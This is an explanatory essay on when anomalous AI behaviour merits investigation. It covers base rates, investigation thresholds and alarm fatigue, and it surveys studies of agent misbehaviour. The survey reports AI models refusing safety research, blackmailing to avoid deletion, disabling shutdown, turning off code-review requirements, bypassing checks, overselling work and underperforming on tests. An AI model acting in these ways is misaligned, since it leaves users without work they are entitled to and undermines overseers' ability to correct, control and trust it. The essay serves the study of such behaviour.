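# When surprising AI behaviour merits a deep investigation

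## Deciding whether an oddity is worth investigating

AI systems often do things that their operators did not expect. A chatbot starts repeating an odd word, or a test score jumps overnight for no known reason. Any such behaviour or measurement is an *anomaly*. Most anomalies have a *mundane explanation*, such as a software bug, an ambiguous instruction, contaminated data or a faulty test. A few are *warning signs*, which means that their cause would lead to serious harm if left alone. A bug and a warning sign can look alike for weeks, and no organisation has the staff to study every anomaly in depth, so somebody has to choose which ones to investigate on limited evidence. Doctors and computer-security engineers have faced this kind of choice for much longer than AI developers, and much of the theory comes from their fields.

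A small case at OpenAI shows how thin the evidence for investigating an oddity can be. In November 2025, after the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and staff began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

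A jump like that has several possible causes. The model might have been copying an internet trend, or somebody might have worded its instructions playfully. Training might also have been teaching the model something nobody intended, in which case the same fault could be shaping habits much harder to spot than a word. OpenAI did not find the goblins especially alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise, and the company looked for the cause. "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, whereas a general trend would have spread more evenly. Staff then compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without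 them. The habit had spread from there to responses that had nothing to do with the Nerdy setting. By the time OpenAI knew this, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins.

There were reasons both for and against letting the matter rest in November. The goblins harmed nobody, and the staff had other work. But the cause was a real fault in training, and an earlier answer would have come in time for GPT-5.5. The rest of this section explains how to weigh such reasons before the cause is known.

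### Looking, containing and concluding

People tend to conflate three decisions that depend on different things: whether to investigate further, whether to restrict the system in the meantime, and what to conclude.

*Triage* means deciding whether an anomaly merits no further effort, a quick check or a deep investigation. A *quick check* takes minutes or hours and can rule out common causes. For example, someone might rerun the task, or rewrite an instruction more clearly and see whether the behaviour goes away. A *deep investigation* takes days to months to establish why a behaviour occurred and how widespread it is. OpenAI's word count in November was a quick check, and the later comparison of training outputs was a deep investigation.

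*Containment* means pausing or restricting an activity while its cause is unknown. Whether to contain depends on how much harm could happen during the wait and what would be lost by pausing. A team can reasonably pause a system it believes is probably fine. It can also investigate for a month without pausing anything if the worst plausible outcome is trivial or slow to develop.

Conclusions should depend on the evidence alone. Disputes about AI systems are sharpest at this stage because the conclusion often depends on what a system knew. Violating the intent of a user or developer is *misalignment* if the system knew it was doing so and a *mistake* if it did not. For example, an *agent*, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, might delete a file of tests that its code was failing. It may have misread the instructions. Or the deletion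 may have raised its score, which would make this a case of *reward hacking*, earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. Even then, the agent may not have known that it was violating anyone's intent, since it may have had no indication that the file was off limits. Investigators can read the *transcript*, the stored record of what the agent saw, wrote and did, and often its *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Both are evidence about what happened, but neither directly shows what the agent knew.

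Deciding whether to investigate an oddity is separate from deciding what explains it. "It is probably a bug" is a guess about what the investigation would find. Even an excellent guess can be a poor reason not to investigate, because the decision also depends on how much effort the investigation would take and what would happen if the guess were wrong. Likewise, opening an investigation or pausing a system doesn't mean a team has found anything wrong with it. If colleagues treat every investigation as an accusation, they will demand proof of a problem before agreeing to investigate.

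Investigators can make two kinds of error. They can dismiss an anomaly that was a warning sign (a *miss*) or treat an anomaly with a harmless cause as a warning sign (a *false alarm*). Any policy that reduces one kind of error tends to increase the other, unless the evidence improves.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The natural starting point for judging an anomaly is the *base rate*, the share of similar past anomalies that had a given kind of cause. When the base rate of real trouble is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that detects 99% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

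Of a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. So 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct, or just under 1 in 100. Axelsson admitted that this figure had surprised him too. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a result by the test's accuracy while overlooking how rare the disease is.

Axelsson was writing about software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer. The site's computers write about a million log records a day, and two attempted intrusions leave traces in perhaps ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 relate to an attack. Under these assumptions, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in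 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. Some of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates well above what he required, and he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would point to a real intrusion.

He concluded that a detector's false alarm rate limits its usefulness far more than its ability to recognise an attack does. The same is true of the medical test. If it caught 100% of cases instead of 99%, a positive result would still be correct only about 1% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy people instead of 1%, that figure would rise to about 9%.

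The fact that most alerts are false doesn't justify ignoring them. The positive test raised the probability of disease from 0.01% to nearly 1%, roughly a hundredfold. If a second test of the same accuracy is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the probability rises to just under 50%. But if the same odd but harmless phrase can trigger two monitoring programs, the second alert adds almost no evidence. Whether 1% is high or low also depends on what is at stake, not just on the accuracy of the tests.

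### The investigation threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an anomaly is a real warning sign. Let *c* be the cost of a deep investigation, *d* the chance that the investigation finds the cause if the danger is real, and *L* the loss that finding it would avert. The expected gain from looking is then p × d × L, and looking is worth the money when

p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the *investigation threshold*, the probability of a real warning sign above which investigating is worth its cost:

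p* = c / (d × L)

The cost *c* includes whatever else the investigators would have done with their time. The chance *d* tends to fall as logs expire and people change the system, so postponing an investigation may make it worse. *L* is the easiest to misjudge, because it covers only the harm that an answer can still prevent, minus the cost of the remedy, and this may be much less than the total damage. In the goblin case, some of the harm could no longer be prevented by the time OpenAI found the cause, because the next model was already training on the affected data.

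The formula so far treats a false alarm as costing nothing beyond the investigation itself. That is too kind. An investigation can also blame a harmless anomaly, and the organisation may then delay a release or retrain a model for no reason. Let *f* be the chance of this when the anomaly is harmless, and *F* the cost of acting on the wrong finding. Looking is then worthwhile when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

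and the threshold rises to (c + f × F) / (d × L + f × F).

In this fictional example, a laboratory notices that an agent under test has written files to a folder outside its task. Based on past experience, the laboratory estimates a 0.5% chance that this is a warning sign. A deep investigation would cost $20,000 and have an even chance of finding the cause, so *d* is 0.5. If a real problem would cause $50 million of avoidable damage, the threshold is $20,000 divided by $25 million, or 0.08%. The estimated probability is about six times higher, so investigating has an expected net gain of $105,000. If the avoidable damage is only $1 million, the threshold rises to 4%, eight times the estimated probability, and investigating at once loses $17,500 on average.

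The evidence is the same in both cases. Two engineers can agree on exactly how likely the files are to be a bug and still disagree about whether to investigate, because they have different losses in mind. Arguing about the transcript won't resolve their disagreement.

False alarms raise these thresholds somewhat. If investigators have a 2% chance of mistaking a harmless anomaly for a real problem, and acting on that mistake costs $500,000, the thresholds become about 0.12% and 5.9%, so the high-stakes case is still clearly worth investigating.

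### Cheap checks first

In the low-stakes case, a less expensive check can come before the $20,000 investigation. Suppose a $200 check would clear 90% of anomalies with mundane causes and would never clear a real warning sign. Among 1,000 anomalies like this one, 5 are real and 995 are mundane. The check would leave the 5 real ones and about 100 mundane ones, so each remaining anomaly would have about a 4.8% chance of being real. This is above the 4% threshold, so a deep investigation would be worthwhile, but only for the anomalies the check could not explain.

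Checking each anomaly before deciding whether to investigate it has a small positive expected value. The laboratory pays $200 for every check and, in about 10% of cases, $20,000 for an investigation, an average of $2,290 per anomaly. The expected gain is $2,500, which leaves about $210. Investigating immediately, without the check, would lose an average of $17,500 per anomaly.

| Expected net value per anomaly | Avoidable loss of $50 million | Avoidable loss of $1 million |
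|---|---|---|
| Investigate at once | +$105,000 | −$17,500 |
| Check first, then investigate what the check does not clear | +$122,710 | +$210 |
| The same, if the check wrongly clears 10% of real warning signs | +$110,220 | −$30 |

Checking first is better even when the stakes are high, because it avoids about 900 pointless investigations in every 1,000. But the bottom row depends on how often the check wrongly dismisses something real, which people seldom measure. In the high-stakes case, if that happens more than about 14% of the time, the laboratory does better to skip the check and investigate straight away.

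Rerunning the system is a weak check for rare behaviour. If a worrying behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, ten reruns will all miss it about 82% of the time. An engineer who then writes "could not reproduce" has learned very little and may have closed the case. If rewording an instruction makes the behaviour disappear, ambiguity was probably part of the cause, but the engineer still doesn't know what the system would do the next time a user is unclear.

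A perfectly accurate check can also be worthless. When the costs of false alarms are included again in the low-stakes case, the threshold is 5.9%. An anomaly that survives the check has a probability of only 4.8%, which is too low to justify a deep investigation. The laboratory will therefore drop the anomaly whatever the check finds, so it gains nothing by spending $200 on the check.

### What information is worth

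That last case illustrates the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting. It is zero if no finding would change the action. The idea developed in mid-twentieth-century decision analysis. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Schlaifer (1959) with measuring it as an expected gain in money. It cites Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) for a version that uses expected utility, which allows for a person's attitude to risk, and Howard (1967) for one based on the most a person should pay for the information.

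Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked through a case in a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A company bidding for a contract doesn't know what the work will cost it or what the lowest competing bid will be. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Howard asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal each number. Knowing its own cost is worth 1/96 of a unit of profit, while knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rival bid, it can choose whether to win, by bidding just below it. If it knows only its own cost, it can adjust its bid and avoid contracts that would lose money, but it still has to guess what bid will win.

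How puzzling an anomaly is does not reliably indicate how much effort it deserves. A baffling quirk can deserve less attention than a dull one if explaining the dull one would help engineers identify which training signal to remove. OpenAI's finding about the Nerdy reward was useful in this way because the company could remove the reward and filter the training data.

Howard's clairvoyant also gives an upper limit on the value of an investigation, since no real investigation can be worth more than perfect knowledge. In the low-stakes example, perfect knowledge of the cause would be worth at most 0.5% of $1 million, or $5,000, so a $20,000 investigation isn't worth doing however good the investigators are. After the cheap check, the limit rises to nearly $48,000, so the same investigation could be worth its cost. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of *d*, so it is a convenient first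 screen.

### Two thresholds in medicine

Besides investigating or dropping the matter, doctors have a third option, treating without waiting for a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out when each option is best. If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only when the probability is between the two thresholds, and its result should then decide whether to treat.

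When no test is available, the decision to treat depends on a single treatment threshold. Let *H* be the harm of treating someone who is healthy and *B* the benefit of treating someone who is ill. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B). A test splits this threshold into two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that at the lower one, the testing threshold, a positive result would raise a patient's probability of disease just to the treatment threshold. Below it, even a positive result would be too weak to justify treatment. At the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, a negative result would lower the probability just to the treatment threshold, and above it the doctor would treat whatever the test showed. The paper adds that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even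 when the probability is slightly above the testing threshold.

The threshold c / (d × L) corresponds to the lower of the two medical thresholds. It depends mainly on the cost of the inquiry, because a deep investigation of an AI anomaly is always expensive, whereas the medical thresholds usually depend mainly on the test's accuracy. There is also an upper threshold, above which it is better to act without investigating. In the $50 million example, assume that the laboratory could avert the whole loss by rolling the system back to an earlier version, without understanding the cause, and that rolling back a harmless system would waste $2 million. An immediate rollback then has a higher expected value than investigating before deciding once the probability that the anomaly is a warning sign passes about 7%. It is a strong assumption, however, that a remedy will work when nobody understands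 the cause. If OpenAI had only told its models to stop mentioning goblins, the reward that produced the mentions would have stayed in place.

Clinical evidence suggests that people do not arrive at such thresholds by instinct. For tuberculosis, the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed put the calculated treatment threshold at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20–50%. The physicians estimated the individual risks close to the values in the literature, and the gap appeared when they had to combine those risks into one threshold. This may be partly because doctors feel worse about harm they inflict than about harm they allow. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Engineers deciding whether to pause a release may well feel the same asymmetry, though this is a guess, because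 it is usually easier to identify who ordered a needless pause than who failed to order a necessary one.

Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* criticises the standard model for treating a test as a yes or no with fixed error rates. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff between yes and no then depends on how probable the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors who follow the model test too little. Checks on AI systems often give graded results too. A behaviour may occur in 3 reruns out of 50, and a team that records this as "mostly not reproduced" loses most of the information from those reruns.

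### Containment while the cause is unknown

Containment needs a calculation of its own, because its benefit does not depend on finding anything out. Let *h* be the chance that a real problem causes its harm during the delay, before the investigation is complete. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × h × L > cost of the pause

where *L* is now the loss that the pause would prevent. Take the $50 million case again, with its 0.5% probability, and suppose a 10% chance that the damage occurs within the two weeks that an investigation takes. The expected harm from carrying on is $25,000. If the agent is running an internal test that can wait, and a two-week pause costs $5,000, the laboratory should pause. If the agent is a product whose suspension would cost $3 million, it should not, at least on these numbers.

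The figures can change within an hour. If the quick check doesn't show that the anomaly is harmless, the probability rises to 4.8% and the expected harm of carrying on rises to about $239,000, so a decision not to pause is worth reconsidering after each check. The comparison should also include partial measures, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, which may remove most of the danger at a small fraction of the cost of stopping it.

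An oddity can merit investigation without containment, or containment without investigation. When the harm would be slow, *h* is close to zero and a team can investigate at leisure with the system running. When the harm would be fast and probably nobody can find the cause, a pause may be sensible even if an investigation is hopeless. Similarly, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy, which is toxic. Hypothetical cases in the tuberculosis literature show how much urgency can lower the threshold for treatment. Clinicians' choices implied a threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, 3.4% for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient with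 possible tuberculous meningitis.

A pause also gives investigators more time, a benefit the rule above leaves out. The rule's main weakness is that people have to apply it when they know least, which is one reason for a laboratory to settle some of these judgements in writing beforehand.

### Guesses, enormous stakes and tired people

The formulas depend on *p* and *L*, which for AI anomalies are mostly guesses. Axelsson called his intrusion figures subjective too, even though he was describing a more familiar problem. It can help to ask whether *p* is above a threshold instead of trying to estimate it exactly. Few people can say confidently whether the probability of a warning sign is 0.5% or 0.2%, but in the $50 million example they only have to say whether it is higher than 1 in 1,250, and they may well agree. Where the answer changes within the range of reasonable guesses, as it does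 in the $1 million example, the calculation at least shows where people disagree. Spending an afternoon on a quick check is then usually more useful than further debate.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If *L* is set at a trillion dollars, because an AI system out of control could do that much damage, the threshold for a $20,000 investigation falls to 1 in 25 million and every anomaly passes. The rule then gives no guidance, and anyone who wants an investigation can get one by describing a bad enough outcome.

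The definitions resolve part of this difficulty. *L* is the loss that this investigation would avert, and most anomalies, even real ones, are many steps from a catastrophe, with other chances to catch the problem along the way. A more frightening story also usually requires more things to go wrong, so its probability should be lower. But some difficulty remains, because a tiny probability of an immense loss can be a good reason to act, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

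A team that sees a thousand anomalies but can carry out only ten deep investigations a month has to rank them. It makes sense to rank them by expected gain for each dollar or week of effort, p × d × L / c. If the imagined catastrophe is the same for every anomaly, *L* cancels out, and the order depends on which anomalies are more likely to be real and which ones an investigation could explain with a reasonable amount of money or time. The team can therefore make a usable list even if its members disagree about how enormous the stakes are.

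Attention also wears out. *Alarm fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alarms when they hear too many, most of which require no action. It is best documented in hospitals. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier studies found that over 80% required no clinical action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* puts the share of alarms that are false or clinically insignificant at 80% to 99%, and describes staff who silence or disable them. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that a person's threshold for alarms goes up over time. She also recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure dropped. Someone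 had silenced the alarm, so the staff noticed late. The patient survived but recovered less well than they had hoped.

Axelsson expected much the same of security staff. No experiments existed for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that by the time half of all alarms are false, most operators have stopped trusting the alarm system. He also repeated old security lore that an attacker should try to get round an alarm system during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

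The threshold formula treats each anomaly in isolation, so it leaves out the effect of false alarms on later responses. A false alarm today makes people less likely to respond properly to a real one next month, which is a harm even if today's investigation took little effort. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than the formula gives, or to filter anomalies better before they reach the people who respond. But raising the threshold without limit would not solve the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on a waiting time.

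False alarms can also be worth studying. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that they deserve the kind of deep analysis that security teams give to real attacks. A single harmless anomaly may fall far below the investigation threshold, but a fault that causes several hundred of them is well above it. Removing that fault cuts the false alarm rate, so the remaining alerts are more likely to be real.

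## How often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation

The calculations in the previous section all depend on the probability that the anomaly is a warning sign, which most people first guess is low. Data analysts have a similar rule of thumb, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It is called Twyman's law, after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman. If a website's sales appear to double overnight, the analyst should first check for a duplicated file.

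The law works for the same reason that most alerts about rare events are false. Recording errors usually produce dramatic results more often than real changes do, though the proportion would shift if recording were more reliable or the world changed faster.

The law applies well to AI test scores, which are figures like any other, but less well to AI behaviour. When a transcript shows an agent deleting the code that monitors it, the deletion usually did happen, but the reason for it is uncertain.

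### Ten behaviours that looked worse than they were

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) is a post about *model forensics*, the investigation of why a model took a harmful or suspicious action. It argues that the reason matters because the remedy depends on it. An agent might delete monitoring code out of confusion, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster. In that case, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But an agent that meant to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter. The post reports that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, and it gives ten examples.

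| What the models did | Explanation that investigators reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory claims about its developer, Anthropic | It took the claims for an attack |
| Claude models refused to help with some AI safety research | They may have taken the requests for attempts to talk them out of their safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks by aggressive methods that users would not endorse | Zeal to finish the task outweighed the risks |
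| Claude Opus 4.1 and other models blackmailed people when they faced deletion | Part of the prompt nudged them towards drastic action |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in behavioural tests | It often treated the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models disabled a mechanism that would shut them down | They were confused about which instruction came first |
| Gemini models took a misaligned action in a test | They recognised what the test was looking for and chose to do it |
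| Gemini 3 Pro used other tools after an instruction to use only one | The instructions did not cover what to do if that tool broke |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to a set of validation questions into its solution | Poor judgement; it stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was running that risk |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test | It read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to score low |

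Some of the ten "benign" cases are not clearly mistakes. Mythos Preview may have been trying to help, but a model can try to help and still know that the user would object to its methods. The Gemini models that recognised a test chose the bad action on purpose, which is harmless only if they are right that it is a test.

### How the investigators reached their explanations

According to the forensics post, Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken the defamatory claims for a *prompt injection* when it invented search results. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a web page or document in the hope that a model will obey it, and Anthropic had trained the model to ignore such text. The invented results look at first like a lie to protect the model's maker. Anthropic examined the episode in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

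This shows that the model wasn't protecting its maker, but it could have ignored the planted text without inventing a replacement. For the same reason, it might have given a made-up answer to a user who asked about a real scandal. Like the goblins, this behaviour was a side effect of training that engineers would want to know about.

In the blackmail tests, a model faces deletion and can try to prevent it by blackmailing a person in the scenario. Two findings suggest that a desire to survive may not explain the blackmail. Hopman and colleagues, whose results the post summarises, removed an instruction from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found separately that sentences in which models reasoned about preserving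 themselves had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

That one instruction accounts for most of the 86%. The 18% that remains is still a high rate of blackmail, nearly one run in five, and needs an explanation.

Removing one factor at a time can also give a misleading picture of causes. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a model called Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company whose main client, according to the company's files, used its product for mass surveillance. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding its concerns to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, but the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Some factors had no visible effect until the stronger ones were gone. The model's own account was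 a poor guide to the causes, because it cited many motives at once and the one it cited most often was not the one with the largest effect.

The most careful investigation in the forensics post is of a case outside the list of ten. It comes from the paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination*, and involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. The model was told to set up an automatic check for type errors, a kind of coding error, in a software library. The check would run whenever anyone tried to save a change, and the model then had to save its own work. The library was already full of type errors, so the check blocked the model. It could either fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its chain of thought often contained remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

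The investigators tested the laziness explanation by reducing the number of errors. If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to do, and the rate did fall smoothly as the errors decreased. If it had instead misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never gave that answer.

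They then looked for signs that the model knew its developer would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A narrow review would miss the shortcut, so a model trying to hide its cheating should ask for one more often after cheating than after honest work. They saw no such pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up.

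That last possibility weakens the result considerably. Hiding a shortcut is good evidence that someone knew it was wrong, but many people openly take shortcuts they know their boss would object to. The model's chain of thought also included rationalisations that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests it knew the two approaches differed.

### Incidents in which agents apparently knew better

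METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI agents, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that count against an innocent explanation. In each, an agent took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR scores the incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript, so METR believes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents.

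METR left out any test designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, which removes one common objection to such catalogues, but it did not try to collect a representative sample. Eighteen of the incidents come from its own tests of agents' abilities. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and picked the most interesting after a quick look. Companies supplied two more incidents anonymously, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more about its failures therefore looks worse in the catalogue than one that publishes nothing.

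Much worse incidents may also be missing from these cases, which METR collected for an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw without an announcement, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

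Thirteen of METR's 44 cases come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which also supplied one of the forensics post's ten benign cases. METR counts agents that knowingly went too far, while the post treats overzealous help as an innocent reason for going too far, so the same conduct could appear on both lists without any disagreement about the facts.

### A rate from real coding sessions

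Neither list can give a rate, because nobody counted the uneventful cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, does have a denominator, which is about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Some of the sessions were Transluce's own, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers.

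Transluce looked for two behaviours. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the transcript supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check or review of the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
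|---|---|---|
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, a project required a second person to approve changes to its main code. The agent turned the requirement off, added its own changes, and turned the requirement back on. It had told the user only that it was merging the work. A bug or an ambiguous instruction would not explain this sequence well.

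There were too many transcripts (8,600) for people to read closely, so a language model, Claude Opus 5, judged them against a written rubric. Transluce's researchers refined the rubric by trying it on 100 random sessions, checking the severe verdicts by hand, and comparing results with a small set they had labelled themselves. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overrule it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. Under the rubric, a case did not count as severe if the agent seemed to believe something false in good faith.

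These precautions are sensible, but Transluce gives no error rate for the finished judge, and at rates this low a small error matters. The 1.9% corresponds to about 95 sessions, and wrongly marking 1% of harmless sessions as severe would produce about half of them. The judge found at most one severe evasion among Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate on ordinary coding work is far below 1%, though it could err more often on projects with elaborate review rules that it might misread.

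The measured rates also depend on which model is the judge. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into 2,904 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, and had 16 language models score the sessions. Some models were consistently harsher than others, and Claude's Sonnet and Opus models were among the more lenient. If Opus 5 is also lenient, the true rates could be higher than Transluce reports.

One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasions, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without those 41, the rate would be about 1.1%. The chance of a severe evasion evidently varies greatly between settings such as that user's projects and Transluce's own office, and the 1.9% figure is an average across the users who happened to share their sessions.

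### Changing the incentives and the instructions

Another way to separate confusion from intent is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its operators would not approve of, such as withholding from a chief executive a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and at random, over more than 600,000 runs and 23 models.

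Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing goals of its own. They included a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals, a threat to replace it, and a human review of its actions. The other six, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour, should matter less to such a model.

To estimate the effect of each feature, the researchers fitted a model of the form

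log(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where the odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not, *b* is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. An effect that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 2% to about 3%, and a rate of 50% to 60%.

In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and between about 30% and 70% for many individual models. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with the humans', raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Instructions also had a large effect, especially those to avoid actions humans would disapprove of or to consult people when unsure. The paper concludes that earlier one-off demonstrations of bad behaviour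 are partly a sign of genuine misalignment in those situations.

The evidence doesn't support a more precise answer than "partly". UK AISI acknowledges that the even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose. A goal conflict might also affect behaviour by drawing the model's attention to an opportunity, even if the model doesn't care much about the goal. When a clearer instruction stops a behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation, but the model might instead have understood its operators and treated whatever they had not forbidden as allowed.

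The study is also relevant to the blackmail result. The first versions of AISI's scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this can distort later comparisons, because the rate of misbehaviour in the final version is partly due to chance and almost any further change will tend to lower it. To limit the problem, they tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

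The 2025 paper that first published the blackmail tests also lists adjustments of this kind. Removing an instruction should therefore produce some drop, whatever the model's inclinations. The actual drop was very large, from 86% to 18%, which divides the odds by about 28. It is good evidence that the instruction mattered in that scenario, but much weaker evidence that the model has no tendency to protect itself.

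### Which cases to count

Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has deleted a file of monitoring code and wants to know how often such behaviour is innocent. Neither the forensics post nor METR's catalogue gives a reliable rate, because neither is a random sample. All ten cases in the forensics post were innocent, but they were chosen to "beat the reader over the head" with a point, as the post acknowledges. Even a random sample of ten would leave a lot of room for doubt. If a quarter of all such alarms were real, ten in a row would still turn out innocent about 6% of the time. METR's catalogue is skewed the other way, because it includes only actions that clearly went against what the user wanted.

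The Transluce figures are closer to what the engineer needs for triage because they are shares of detected problems. Among SWE-chat sessions with any monitor evasion, about 13% had a severe case. The share for overselling was about 5%. However, a case that Transluce counts as severe need not be a warning sign or even a knowing violation.

The engineer faces the *reference-class problem*. Any case belongs to many groups with different base rates, and there is no way to calculate which group to use. The file's deletion belongs with other coding anomalies, other deletions, other acts by this particular model, and other acts that happen to weaken oversight. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. A log of the laboratory's own past anomalies and the causes staff found, dull cases included, would probably be a better guide than any published figure.

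A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. In the earlier $50 million example, the threshold for investigating was a 0.08% chance of a real problem, so an engineer who believed that 99% of such alarms were innocent should still investigate.

An innocent motive also doesn't reduce the damage. Transluce found that overeagerness was often behind severe evasions, with agents describing a skipped check as "pragmatic". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes this sort of behaviour to something like subconscious drives combined with motivated reasoning, without coherent bad goals or intentional sabotage. It argues that the problem would still eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. The suspected cause is training that rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to grade.

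If that is right, many cases will fall somewhere between misalignment and mistake. The forensics post also allows that one part of a model might drive a behaviour while another part represents disapproval of it, in which case there may be no clear answer to whether the model knew.

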